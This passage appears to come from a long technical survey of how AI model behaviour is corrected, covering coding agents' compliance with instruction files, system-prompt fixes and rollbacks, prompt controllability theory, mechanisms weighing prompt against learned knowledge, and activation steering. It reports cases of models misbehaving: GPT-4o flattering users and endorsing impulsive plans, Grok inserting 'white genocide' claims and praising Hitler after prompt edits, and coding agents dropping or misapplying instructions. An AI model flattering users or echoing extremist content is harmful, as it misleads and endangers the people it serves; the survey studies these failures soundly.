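Compliance fell as a session went on, with the odds that the agent would add the comment dropping by about 5.6% on average with each further function. Much of the decline came early, and in a typical session with an omission, the agent first left out the comment at the fourth function. McMillan noticed this pattern while analysing the data, without having planned to test for it, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. Compliance could be worse for an instruction that takes more thought than adding a fixed comment.

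Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, collected 621 versions of instruction files from real projects and 6,541 changes that agents had made to the code, and wrote scripts to check individual instructions. The agents complied more often than not, but they tended to follow a given instruction either consistently or never, depending on the type of instruction and the agent. A programmer therefore can't assume that an agent that follows some instructions in a file will follow the others.

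For important rules, a check outside the model is safer than written instructions alone. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into automatic checks. Compliance was 88.3% with the tool and 67.0% with the same rules only in the prompt. In another study the paper cites, a policy file was available but not loaded automatically, and agents opened it in 12 of 347 runs without a reminder.

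Agents can make wrong decisions by following instruction files that weren't updated when the code changed. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex with outdated files. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* reports that the agents followed the file instead of the current code in about 90% of their choices. Adding one sentence raised the share of choices that agreed with the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. This edit corrected most of the errors caused by the outdated instructions, but someone first had to notice the problem. According to *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), 74% of the directives in one collection of rule files gave no reason, which makes it harder for a later reader to tell whether a rule still applies.

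Evidence is mixed on whether the files improve the finished work. Voria and colleagues cite an experiment in which files written by developers slightly raised the share of problems that agents solved, files written by language models slightly lowered it, and costs rose by about 20%.

### When a company edits the system prompt

A chatbot's developer can correct it for all users at once by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT flatter its users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company described the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

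The update had reached users by Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt and said this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. OpenAI gave no measurements of the new prompt's effect, but evidently did not consider the prompt enough.

OpenAI traced the fault to training. Among other changes, it had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and it believed this had weakened the reward signal that limited flattery. The prompt could only counteract what this training had already put into the weights. The rollback removed those weights, along with any improvements in the update. Neither step fixed the training process or the pre-release tests, which had not specifically checked for sycophancy, so OpenAI announced changes to both. It also said that stored memories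 had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Undoing that edit removed the cause without retraining the model. To prevent a repeat, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, require a review before employees could change them, and monitor Grok around the clock.

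These measures did not prevent a worse failure in July, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. In its apology of 12 July, xAI blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had added old instructions to the bot's prompt. Its engineers identified the lines responsible by removing instructions and testing the results. One line told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to echo extremist users. xAI deleted the instructions and said that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The faulty change was in the prompt, but the same lines might have had a milder effect on a model with different weights.

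Deleting the lines could not remove Grok's earlier posts. A few days later, xAI reported that when users asked its new model, Grok 4, for its surname, the model searched the web and found a meme about the July posts, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The company changed the prompt again.

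## Why does a language model sometimes resist a correction in its prompt?

Even telling Qwen2.5-7B the right answer did not fix all of its trivia errors. For the errors that remained, the model's weights may prevent any prompt from producing the right answer. Or a different prompt might have worked, but this one had too little effect compared with the other influences on the output.

### Which outputs can a prompt reach?

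In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) study this with control theory. Part of the prompt, x₀, is fixed, and the person steering the model can add up to k tokens, u, in front of it. The reachable output set, $R_y^k(x_0)$, contains every output y that the model generates for at least one choice of u. The model always picks its most likely next token, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

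Nobody can list this set in full for a real model, so Bhargava and colleagues define a measure that works on a sample of cases. Each case consists of a fixed text x₀ and a desired output y. A model is k-ε controllable on these cases if

$\Pr\{y \notin R_y^k(x_0)\} \le \epsilon$

A model is k-ε controllable on a set of cases if adding k or fewer tokens to the prompt can produce the desired output in all but at most a share ε of them. For example, if ten added tokens are enough in 97 cases out of 100, the model is k-ε controllable on those 100 cases with k = 10 and ε = 0.03.

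### How fixed text can outweigh added text

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which tokens exchange information through attention. An attention layer uses its weights to compute a list of numbers, called a value vector, for each token. Its output at each position is an average of these vectors in which some tokens count more than others. Each token's share of the average is positive and the shares add up to 1, so one token's share can grow only if others shrink.

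The output at position i of the fixed text therefore has two parts, one from the fixed tokens and one from the added tokens:

$Y^i = Y_x^i + Y_u^i$

Suppose the layer should produce a certain target output. The added part then has to cancel whatever in the fixed part points away from the target. Bhargava and colleagues prove that its size is limited:

$\|Y_u^i\| \le \dfrac{k e^{\alpha}}{g_i + k e^{\alpha}}\,\sigma_v M_u$

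The fraction is the largest share of attention that k added tokens can get. $g_i$ measures how strongly position i attends to the fixed tokens, and $e^{\alpha}$ is the upper limit on how strongly it can attend to one added token. The rest of the formula limits the size of the added tokens' value vectors. $M_u$ is the largest size of an added token's input vector. $\sigma_v$, the largest singular value of the weight matrix that produces the value vectors, is the greatest factor by which that matrix can lengthen a vector. The exponent α depends in the same way on the largest singular values of the two weight matrices that determine attention.

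The self-attention control theorem follows from this limit. Let $\|Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\|$ be the size of the unwanted part when the layer processes the fixed text alone. The target is unreachable if, at any position,

$\|Y_{x,\perp}^{\max,i}\| > \dfrac{k e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\,\sigma_v M_u$

For example, let the unwanted part be 3, with $g_i = 8$, $e^{\alpha} = 2$ and $\sigma_v M_u = 1$. The right side is then $k/4$, so no prompt with fewer than 12 added tokens can work. With 11 tokens, the fixed text keeps at least 8/30 of the attention, which leaves at least 0.80 of the unwanted part, and the added tokens can offset at most 22/30, or 0.73. With 12 tokens, both figures are 0.75, so the theorem no longer rules out the target, but it doesn't guarantee that any 12 tokens will reach it.

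The more strongly the layer attends to the fixed text, the more tokens it takes to overcome that text. A remark in the paper's appendix suggests that a larger $g_i$ may make targets easier to reach, but this contradicts the inequality.

The theorem covers a single attention layer. A language model has dozens, with nonlinear steps between them, and Bhargava and colleagues call analyzing the whole stack an open problem. The theorem also requires the layer to match a target exactly, whereas a model gives the right answer whenever the right token has the highest score. The theorem does show that a correction can fail when the rest of the prompt outweighs it. This differs from the cancellation in the small lending networks, which came from opposing weights.

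### What ten added tokens can do

Bhargava and colleagues also measured controllability in three language models from 2023: Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The fixed texts were passages from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the desired output was always a single token. A search program looked for ten or fewer tokens that, when added to the fixed text, would make the model produce the desired token.

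| Desired next token | Share reached with at most 10 added tokens |
|---|---|
| The word that really came next in the article | At least 97% in all three models |
| Each of the 75 tokens the model considered likeliest | At least 85% in all three models |
| A token drawn at random from the model's whole ranking | 46% in Falcon-7b |

The first row comes from 5,000 passages of 8 to 32 tokens, and the second from only 25 passages. In the third test, the number of added tokens needed hardly depended on how unlikely the desired token was at first. Adding four or fewer sometimes made one of the least likely tokens the most likely.

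These results show only that such prompts exist. An optimisation program searched for prompts that would produce the desired token, and the prompts did not have to make sense as sentences. The results don't show that a person could write such a prompt, or that a truthful statement of the facts would have the same effect. Where the program failed, a suitable prompt may still exist, so the true shares could be higher.

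As with images, a changed answer is poor evidence of a correction. The second row shows that ten tokens can make a model produce most of 75 different continuations of the same passage, many of them wrong.

Longer answers are much harder to reach. For a given question, each prompt produces one answer, so there can't be more reachable answers than prompts. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so prompts of up to ten tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of the possible eleven-token answers. Most of the unreachable answers are gibberish, but some could be sensible. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument that also covers models that choose their tokens at random.

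They also prove that deciding whether a working prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete. A proposed prompt is quick to check, but no known method can quickly find one, or rule one out, in every case. This holds even for one question with one desired answer. The result concerns the hardest cases, which the proof builds using special transformers, and ordinary cases may be easier. Still, a user whose corrections keep failing can't expect any tool to determine quickly and reliably whether further attempts could work.

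### When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

A correction also has to compete with what the model learned in training. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested this with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can continue with "Apple", which it learned in training, or copy "Google" from the prompt. Across 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small, with 117 million weights, favoured the prompt's answer in 96%, while Pythia-6.9B, with 6.9 billion, did so in about 70%.

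To find out where the answers came from, the researchers converted the output of each part of the network into token scores. The attention heads, units that work side by side in each attention layer, had the most influence. GPT-2 small has 144 of them. Several heads in the later layers raised the score of the prompt's word relative to the learned word. Two others lowered it relative to the learned word, and they accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the prompt's word.

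The two opposing heads also attended mainly to the word in the prompt. They favoured "Apple" by lowering the score of "Google" and did little to raise the score of "Apple". Switching both off reduced the share of learned answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the prompt's word by five raised that share to about 50%, and doing the same to three heads in Pythia brought its share to about the same level.

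In this experiment the learned answer is true and the prompt is false. The reverse holds when a user corrects an outdated fact, but the same heads would presumably work against that correction too, because the mechanism depends on which word the prompt contains, not on whether it is true. The prompt also overrode the learned answer less often when the two were similar in meaning. For the most similar pairs, Pythia kept the learned answer in almost 45% of cases. If this holds for real corrections, it may be harder to replace a fact with a closely related one, such as a neighbouring country, than with something quite different.

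Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiments and found a flaw in the data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only sentences that GPT-2 completed correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, but just 5,179 of the 10,000 met that condition. The main result still held on a cleaned set of 6,098 prompts, where GPT-2 followed the prompt 95% of the time.

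They then varied the prompt, replacing "Redefine" with another word in one version. In another, they kept the false statement but followed it with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone, so that the model could not just finish the same sentence again. The table shows how often GPT-2 gave the learned answer, both normally and with the two opposing heads amplified.

| Prompt | Normal | Heads amplified |
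|---|---|---|
| "Review", then the sentence repeated | 2% | 31% |
| "Fact Check", then the sentence repeated | 3% | 32% |
| "Redefine", then the sentence repeated | 5% | 46% |
| "Assess", then the sentence repeated | 6% | 49% |
| "Redefine", then a question | 50% | 94% |

Switching to a question had about as much effect as amplifying the heads. Much of GPT-2's apparent obedience to the prompt therefore came from repeating a sentence it had just processed, so a test that uses the same wording twice will overstate how well a correction works. The 94% needs some caution because it excludes nearly a third of the prompts. On those, the amplified model gave neither answer because the heads had suppressed the false word without restoring the true one.

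Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model released in 2024, kept the learned answer in 15% of the prompts with repeated sentences. One head strongly promoted the prompt's word, while support for the learned word was spread over many heads. Dotsinski and colleagues tried switching off the head that promoted the prompt's word and, separately, amplifying the two heads that most strongly promoted the learned word. Neither had much effect, and the share of learned answers rose only to about 22%. Their method of reading scores from inside the network may be less reliable for larger models, so they can't tell whether Llama lacks specialised heads or the method missed them.

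The subject of the prompt mattered too. More than half of the GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of these contained the answer, such as one asking who makes the "Honda Aviator". Amplifying the two GPT-2 heads worked mainly on such prompts. In most other subject areas, the false answer still prevailed. An engineer who adjusted these heads to make the model keep its learned facts would therefore succeed on prompts about motorcycles but not on those about films.

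All of these were base models, without the further training that makes a chatbot, and Dotsinski and colleagues hesitate to extend their conclusions to chatbots. They also point out that the ideal balance between the prompt and what the model learned in training depends on the use. A system that answers questions from supplied documents should follow its prompt, whereas one that strangers may try to mislead should rely on its training. The coding agents that followed outdated instruction files show the risk of deferring to the prompt too readily.

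### Layers that compensate for a change

Other parts of a network can make up for a change in one part. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a model with 7 billion weights from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. For each of 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of one layer with the output the same layer had produced for a different prompt, an operation called ablation. They then measured how much every later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer.

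When the researchers ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The late MLP layers, which process each token separately after attention, also changed. In the intact network, they often lower the score of the leading token. When that token lost support, they lowered its score less.

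In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. For example, where removing a layer's direct contribution would otherwise have lowered the answer's score by 10 points, the score fell by only about 3. The model showed this backup behaviour even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns to work without them. Earlier researchers had suspected that dropout caused such behaviour. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would favour backups, but they call this conjecture.

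They describe the two patterns with the formula y = x + f, where x is what one component contributes and f is the response of later ones. With erasure, f = −x, so y is 0 whatever x is. With self-repair, f is 0 while x has its normal value, and becomes that value if someone sets x to 0. Either way, y doesn't change when x does. Switching off x to see whether it matters can therefore mislead, as deleting one of the two fraud warnings did.

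All the evidence for the Hydra effect comes from such internal ablations. Correcting a prompt is different because the network computes every layer from the new text. The later layers may then support the new answer instead of restoring the old one, and the experiments don't show which happens. The damping by late MLP layers is more relevant to prompts because it also occurs in the intact network. If a correction makes a new token the top prediction, these layers would probably lower that token's score too. That could narrow its lead, but there is no evidence that it brings back the old answer.

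### What added text cannot change

Some limits apply however well a person words the correction. Researchers usually study them with inputs that are more flexible than words. A soft prompt is a series of vectors placed before the text that a program can set to any values, including ones that correspond to no word. Prefix-tuning adds such vectors in the attention layers. Both methods keep the model's weights frozen. If no soft prompt of a certain length can make the model do something, no ordinary prompt of that length can either.

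*Rethinking Efficient Tuning Methods from a Unified Perspective* (2023) writes the output of an attention layer with a prefix as

(1 − λ) × attention over the original text + λ × attention over the prefix

where λ is the share of attention that the prefix gets. Suppose a prompt contains a customer's old address and her new one, and a layer gives the old address 75% of its attention and the new one 25%. A prefix that attracts half of the attention reduces these shares to 37.5% and 12.5%. The old address still gets three times as much as the new one. Changing the layer's weights could reverse the ratio, but no prefix can do so within that layer.

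In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) base their account of prompting on the fact that a prefix can't change the relative attention within the original text and can only push a layer's output in a fixed direction. They conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but can't teach it tasks that need new attention patterns. They add that soft prompts and prefixes are less expressive than full fine-tuning, even with the same number of trainable parameters. In a deep network, however, the push in one layer changes what the next layer receives, so attention there can shift. Fixed relative attention within a layer therefore doesn't prove that a whole chatbot will keep using the old address.

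*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs two training examples that share a token but need different outputs. No soft prompt, however long, can make a frozen single-layer transformer produce both outputs, but fine-tuning its weights can.

The position of a correction also matters. These proofs place the added tokens before the text, while a user normally types a correction after the model has misunderstood her. Language models compute each token's activations only from that token and earlier ones, so a later correction can't change the activations for the original request, only what comes after the correction. This may be one reason Gemini did better when it received a clarification before the ambiguous request, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

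Because λ is a share, giving the prompt more influence leaves less for the question. Yu and colleagues show that if the prompt is much shorter than the answer, its effect fades as the answer grows, because the model's own output takes up more of the attention. They also show that a prompt much longer than the question and answer together makes the model give almost the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. They recommend keeping prompt length roughly proportional to answer length.

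The first result fits McMillan's finding that Claude Code's compliance fell during a session, though the length of the instruction file made no detectable difference in that study. The theorems show only that the effects appear at some length, which depends on the network, and Yu and colleagues support them with only small experiments. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) moves the prefix's contribution out of the attention average to avoid the trade-off, but this requires adding trained weights to the model, so it is no longer an input edit.

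Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, explain the limits of prompting in terms of probability. They argue that a model trained on many tasks behaves like a Bayesian predictor, which starts with beliefs formed in training and updates them using the evidence in the prompt. Suppose training has left the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of an old fact, and a user's remark is ten times as likely if the fact has changed as if it hasn't. The odds become 99 to 10, so the model still gives the old answer. A quotation from an official notice might be a thousand times as likely if the fact has changed, which would make the odds 99 to 1,000 and reverse the answer.

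Evidence in the prompt can't help if training left out the right possibility. For example, a predictor trained only on coins that land heads either 20% or 80% of the time always forecasts a mixture of the two, so no sequence of tosses will make it predict heads with a probability of 95%. Genewein and colleagues conclude that only changing the weights can overcome limits of this kind. They tested the theory on small networks trained for the purpose, and it will describe a commercial chatbot less exactly.

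### Proofs that prompts can do anything

Other theorems seem to contradict this. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024), in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator*, prove that a prefix on a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that a single finite-size transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt.

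Both sets of theorems can be true because they make different assumptions. The universality results prove that a suitable transformer exists. Yu and colleagues note that the transformer in the Turing-completeness proof is specially constructed so that the prompt works like a program on a general-purpose computer. They likewise describe the approximation results as showing that someone can design transformers with this property. A bank or a chatbot user has a particular model whose weights come from training on text, and these proofs don't guarantee that it is suitable.

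A prefix also differs from a text prompt in that it can consist of any numbers. Greater precision requires a longer prefix, and Petrov and colleagues give bounds on the length needed to approximate a function to a given accuracy. A prompt that exists in theory may therefore be too long to use.

Yu and colleagues prove that designers can build a transformer that can be prompted, with ordinary text, to give any chosen set of answers, provided they know all the questions in advance and the answers have a maximum length. Without the limit on answer length, there are sets of questions for which no transformer can do this with prompts of reasonable length. In the proof, two questions become harder for the transformer to tell apart as the prompt grows, so it can't answer both correctly.

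### From one answer to many

A prompt that corrects the cases it was tested on may still fail on the next one. Yu and colleagues calculate how many test cases are enough to guarantee that a prompt's success rate on them is close to its success rate in general. The number grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For a prompt of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, their formula gives about 94,000 cases as enough to be 95% sure that the two rates differ by no more than 10 percentage points.

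The number is so large because the guarantee covers every possible ten-token prompt at once, including one that a search program chose because it happened to suit those cases. Someone who writes a correction first and then tests it on fresh cases needs far fewer, about 185 for the same accuracy and confidence, according to a standard statistical bound.

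## Is it better to change the model's activations than its input?

A person who edits an image can't be sure that the network will recognise the object she adds. Changing the activations avoids this problem, because she sets them to the values they would have if the network had recognised the object. This can correct decisions that went wrong because the network missed a detail in the image. There is less reason to change a language model's activations, because a prompt can state the missing fact in words, and simple ways of changing activations usually control the output less well than a good prompt.

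### Supplying a detail that the network missed

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite (2025), in *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network*, give the example of a network that classifies a picture as a freight train. Someone wants to know whether it would still do so if the train carried passengers. She can paint a passenger car into the picture, but the network "may still misinterpret the modified image". If its answer stays the same, she can't tell whether passenger cars make no difference or the network failed to recognise this one. Their method leaves the picture alone and changes the activations that normally indicate a passenger car:

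1. Collect pictures with and without the concept, here a passenger car. The main experiments used 200 of each.
2. Run the network on all of them and score each neuron by how well its activations separate the two groups.
3. Select the neurons with the highest scores, adding more until the results on a small validation set stop improving.
4. For each selected neuron, calculate its median activation when the concept is present and when it is absent.
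5. Run the network on a new picture and overwrite the selected neurons with one set of medians. The later layers then compute the output from these values.

The score in step 2 is

$r = 1 - \int \min(f_P(a), f_N(a))\,da$

where $f_P$ and $f_N$ are the distributions of the neuron's activation $a$ with and without the concept. If the distributions don't overlap, $r$ is 1, and if they are identical, it is 0.

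The researchers tested the method on computer-drawn trains, using a network with about 2 million neurons and about 99% accuracy. The network decides whether a train is "type A", which covers war trains and empty trains. A war train has both a reinforced car and a passenger car. If a picture shows a passenger car but no reinforced car, switching on the neurons for reinforced cars should therefore change the answer to type A. In other pictures the same change should make no difference, for example because the train is already type A. The table shows how often the network gave the expected output.

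| Concept | Neurons changed | Switched on, output should stay | Switched on, output should change | Switched off, output should stay | Switched off, output should change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty train | 14 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Passenger car | 21 | 98.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% | 91.0% |
| Reinforced car | 18 | 99.0% | 99.8% | 99.4% | 92.0% |
| War train | 11 | 100.0% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

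The method still worked in more than 90% of cases with only 60 labelled pictures in total, and using more than about 300 brought no further improvement.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite also used it to correct real errors. They took type A trains that the network had wrongly rejected and checked its activations with a probe, a small additional model trained to detect whether a concept is present in them. When the picture contained a reinforced car but the probe did not detect one, switching on that concept corrected the output in 96.1% of cases. For missed passenger cars, it did so in 98.7%. The person making such a correction needs to know what the picture shows, but not the rule that makes it a type A train, whereas the gradient edits to photographs required the correct class.

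The network must already distinguish the concept. The 20 best neurons for each concept in the table predicted its presence with an average accuracy of 97% to 99%. For long wagons, which are irrelevant to type A, the best 20 reached only 60%, so there were no suitable neurons to switch on.

Switching on one concept can also leave the network in a contradictory state. When the researchers switched on "empty train" in pictures of trains with passenger cars, the probe for passenger cars changed to absent in 95.6% of cases. But when they switched on "passenger car" in pictures of empty trains, the probe for empty trains changed to absent in only 2%. The network had apparently not learned that a train with a passenger car isn't empty. A real picture of a passenger car would rarely cause this contradiction, because the probe for empty trains was about 99% accurate on ordinary pictures. Editing the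 input makes the network recompute all its activations, while changing an activation affects other concepts only through connections the network has learned.

The method also worked on photographs of German traffic signs, where the network gave the expected output in 91% to 100% of cases. It needed more neurons, 43 for a black band across the sign and 148 for a black symbol, perhaps because these symbols vary so much.

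Results were weaker with ImageNet photographs. The researchers selected 109 neurons that respond to the face of one dog breed, the Rhodesian ridgeback. Covering the dogs' faces reduced the network's accuracy on this breed from 70% to 36%, and switching on the neurons raised it to 64%. Among 329 uncovered photographs of ridgebacks that the network had misclassified, the same change corrected 48%. These results are less informative about correction than the train results, because anyone who can identify a ridgeback's face already knows the breed. The tests also covered only photographs of ridgebacks, so they don't measure how often the change would make the network mistake another breed for a ridgeback.

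### Correcting concepts by design

A developer can build a network so that people can correct its intermediate findings. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first turns an input into a list of concepts that people understand, such as whether an X-ray shows a fracture, and the second calculates the decision from that list alone. With $h$ for the first part and $g$ for the second, the decision is

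$\hat{y} = g(h(x))$

A doctor who disagrees with an entry replaces it, and the model calculates $g(c')$ from the corrected list $c'$. The list is an editable input to $g$, the second part of the model, so a correction can still fail if the weights in $g$ cancel its effect. But an auditor can examine $g$ as she would a loan scorer.

This design requires concept labels for the training data, and it loses information if the list of concepts is incomplete. Xiong, Dong and colleagues note in *Intervening in Black Box* (2025) that the design often makes a classifier less accurate than an ordinary network of the same kind.

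Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a way to add such corrections to an existing network. One of their examples is a classifier that mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and a user who corrects concepts such as "fierce" and "timid". The procedure has three steps:

1. Using a small labelled dataset, train a probe $q$ that predicts the concepts from the activations $z$ of one layer.
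2. When a user enters corrected concepts $c'$, search for new activations $z'$ that minimise $\lambda L(q(z'), c') + d(z, z')$. The first term penalises disagreement between the probe's prediction and the user's concepts, and the second penalises distance from the original activations.
3. Pass $z'$ through the remaining layers to get the new decision.

The formula has the same structure as the one Wachter and colleagues used to find changes to a loan application, but it is used to find changes to activations instead of inputs, and the target is a set of concepts instead of a decision. A doctor could overrule the network's diagnosis directly, but Laguna and colleagues point out that she may know the findings without knowing how they combine into a diagnosis.

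They also define a measure of how much such corrections help, called intervenability:

$\mathbb{E}[\,L(f(x), y) - L(g(z'), y)\,]$

This is the average fall in the network's error, $L$, when a user corrects concepts. The original prediction is $f(x)$, the prediction after the correction is $g(z')$, and the right answer is $y$. A standard error measure is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. Raising that probability from 0.4 to 0.8 reduces the error from 0.92 to 0.22, a gain of about 0.69. A negative average means that true corrections make the network worse on average.

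The tests covered artificial tabular data, animal and bird photographs, two general image collections and two sets of chest X-rays. For the general images, a language model proposed the concepts and a second model labelled them, so neither step needed a person. A program simulated the user by entering true concept values. The corrections improved unmodified networks on the artificial data, the animal photographs and CIFAR-10, one of the general collections. Correcting the concepts that the probe was least certain about helped faster than correcting concepts chosen at random.

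On the chest X-rays, the corrections did not reliably improve the unmodified networks' answers, even when they implied the correct answer. The task was to decide whether an X-ray showed any abnormal finding, and the concepts were mostly individual findings, so a doctor who entered "fracture" had already answered the question. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not rely much on these concepts. A probe can detect a fracture in the activations even if the later layers barely use that information.

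To fix this, they retrained the later layers to respond to corrected concepts. Corrections then worked better on the X-rays than they did in a concept bottleneck model. Without any corrections, the retrained network scored 0.808 on one of the X-ray datasets, compared with 0.789 for the original network and 0.765 for the bottleneck model. The score is the probability that a model ranks a random abnormal X-ray above a random normal one. A hospital that can't change the weights would have to use the original network, where the corrections failed.

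Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022), in *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, describe another way a probe can mislead. Suppose a network stores the same fact in two neurons but uses only one for its decision. The probe may learn to read the other, and editing that neuron doesn't change the decision. They hid random activations from the probe while training it, so that it had to learn from all the neurons that carry the fact. When they told an image classifier whether each picture showed an animal or a vehicle, its accuracy rose from about 51% to 53% with an ordinary probe and to 54% with one trained this way.

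Another experiment simulated two cars at a junction and hid nearby traffic from one of them. The cars avoided a collision in only 86% of trials. When a probe changed the affected car's activations to show the true traffic, the figure rose above 99%, about the same as for cars with correct inputs. Someone who could restore the hidden inputs would therefore not have needed to change the activations.

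Changing activations can still save time when both options are available. In the click experiments by Sofiiuk and colleagues, adjusting activations took slightly more clicks per object than editing the image, but the program responded to each click much faster.

### Steering compared with prompting

Most activation changes in language models are a form of steering. A developer collects the model's activations on texts that show a certain behaviour and on texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a steering vector $z$. While the model writes, a program adds it to the activations $A$ at every token:

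$A' = A + \alpha z$

The number $\alpha$ sets the vector's strength, and a negative $\alpha$ pushes the model towards the opposite behaviour. The same vector works for any question.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) compared steering with prompting on goals of increasing precision. For example, a model might have to express autonomy at the first level, do so by describing choices as self-made at the second, and include the word "self-authored" at the third. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for how well they met the goal, followed the user's request and read fluently. The table gives the combined scores for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over goals about personality, sentiment and language. RePS trains the steering vector instead of computing it by subtracting averages.

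| Method | General goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Prompt without examples | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Steering, difference of averages | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Steering, RePS | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

Steering the model's activations matched prompting on general goals but fell far behind on exact wording. Stronger steering usually brought the answers closer to the goal, but past a certain point the model followed the user's request less well and wrote less fluently. Even strong steering often failed to produce the exact wording. A correction such as "the meeting is on Tuesday" needs this precision, so a prompt suits it better.

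Whether steering works better than a prompt also depends on the type of behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that steering scored slightly higher than a prompt on personality traits (90.8 versus 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 versus 89.1). It suggests that steering can strengthen tendencies already present in the model but has trouble adding knowledge that isn't active in the context.

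A poor result may also come from a poor steering vector. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) varied only the activations used to build the vector, and the success rate changed substantially. The best vectors came from activations taken when the model was about to produce the behaviour, rather than from text that merely contained it.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, improved steering by studying how prompts work. A prompt also changes the activations, and they measured this by running the model on the same answer with and without the instruction. The instruction had a strong effect at some tokens and almost none at others, whereas ordinary steering pushes equally hard at every token. Their method therefore calculates a separate strength for each one:

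$A' = A + \alpha\,\lambda(A)\,z$

The function $\lambda(A)$ is a small trained formula that uses a token's activations to determine how strongly to apply the vector. In one version, the researchers trained the function and the vector to reproduce the changes that a prompt causes, and applied both at every layer.

This version did better than prompting on two of three tests. On personality traits, when the answers were equally coherent, it scored 92.5, 96.4 and 83.9 with three different models, while prompting scored 91.5, 95.7 and 71.6. Simple steering by difference of averages scored about 30 with two of the models and 35 with the third. On AxBench, which has 500 concepts and a maximum score of 2, this version scored 0.871 with a small model and 1.120 with a larger one, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. With the small model, however, its answers were less relevant to the question.

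The third test used formatting instructions, such as dividing an answer into two sections. Gemma-2-9B followed 72% of them with the best all-layer version of the method, compared with 86% with a prompt. Part of the gap is because one vector can't specify a number of sections. Combining a prompt with a single-layer version of the method worked best, raising the share from 86% to 93% with Gemma-2-9B and from 62% to 86% with Mistral-7B, though Mistral's answers became less coherent.

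For the personality and formatting tests, Heyman and Vandeputte trained their method on answers that a prompt had produced, keeping mainly the successful ones. The method can make a working prompt more reliable, but it is little help to someone who hasn't found a prompt that works at all.

### Does steering make answers more accurate?

These comparisons mostly measure whether a model shows a chosen behaviour, not whether its decisions become right. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to measuring correction, because it tested whether models can judge an argument's logic without being swayed by how believable its content is. The scores below are for English and combine accuracy with a penalty for being swayed by believability.

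| Method | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | 81.7 | 69.9 |
| Steering | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 98.6 | 98.8 |

Steering clearly outperformed this prompt and came close to fine-tuning. But it also sharply reduced performance on factual questions, because it suppresses the meaning of the text. An operator would therefore want to use it only for logic questions, and would need a reliable way to recognise them.

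Single facts may be hard to change by steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports an informal attempt to steer Gemma 3 models of several sizes into answering that a caracara, a kind of falcon, is an owl. The smaller models gave the false answer at some steering strengths, but the larger ones became incoherent first. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, which would fit the self-repair that McGrath and colleagues observed. Readers objected that the test used the simplest kind of steering and that better vectors or more layers might succeed. The test also pushed the models away from the truth, so correcting a false belief might be easier.

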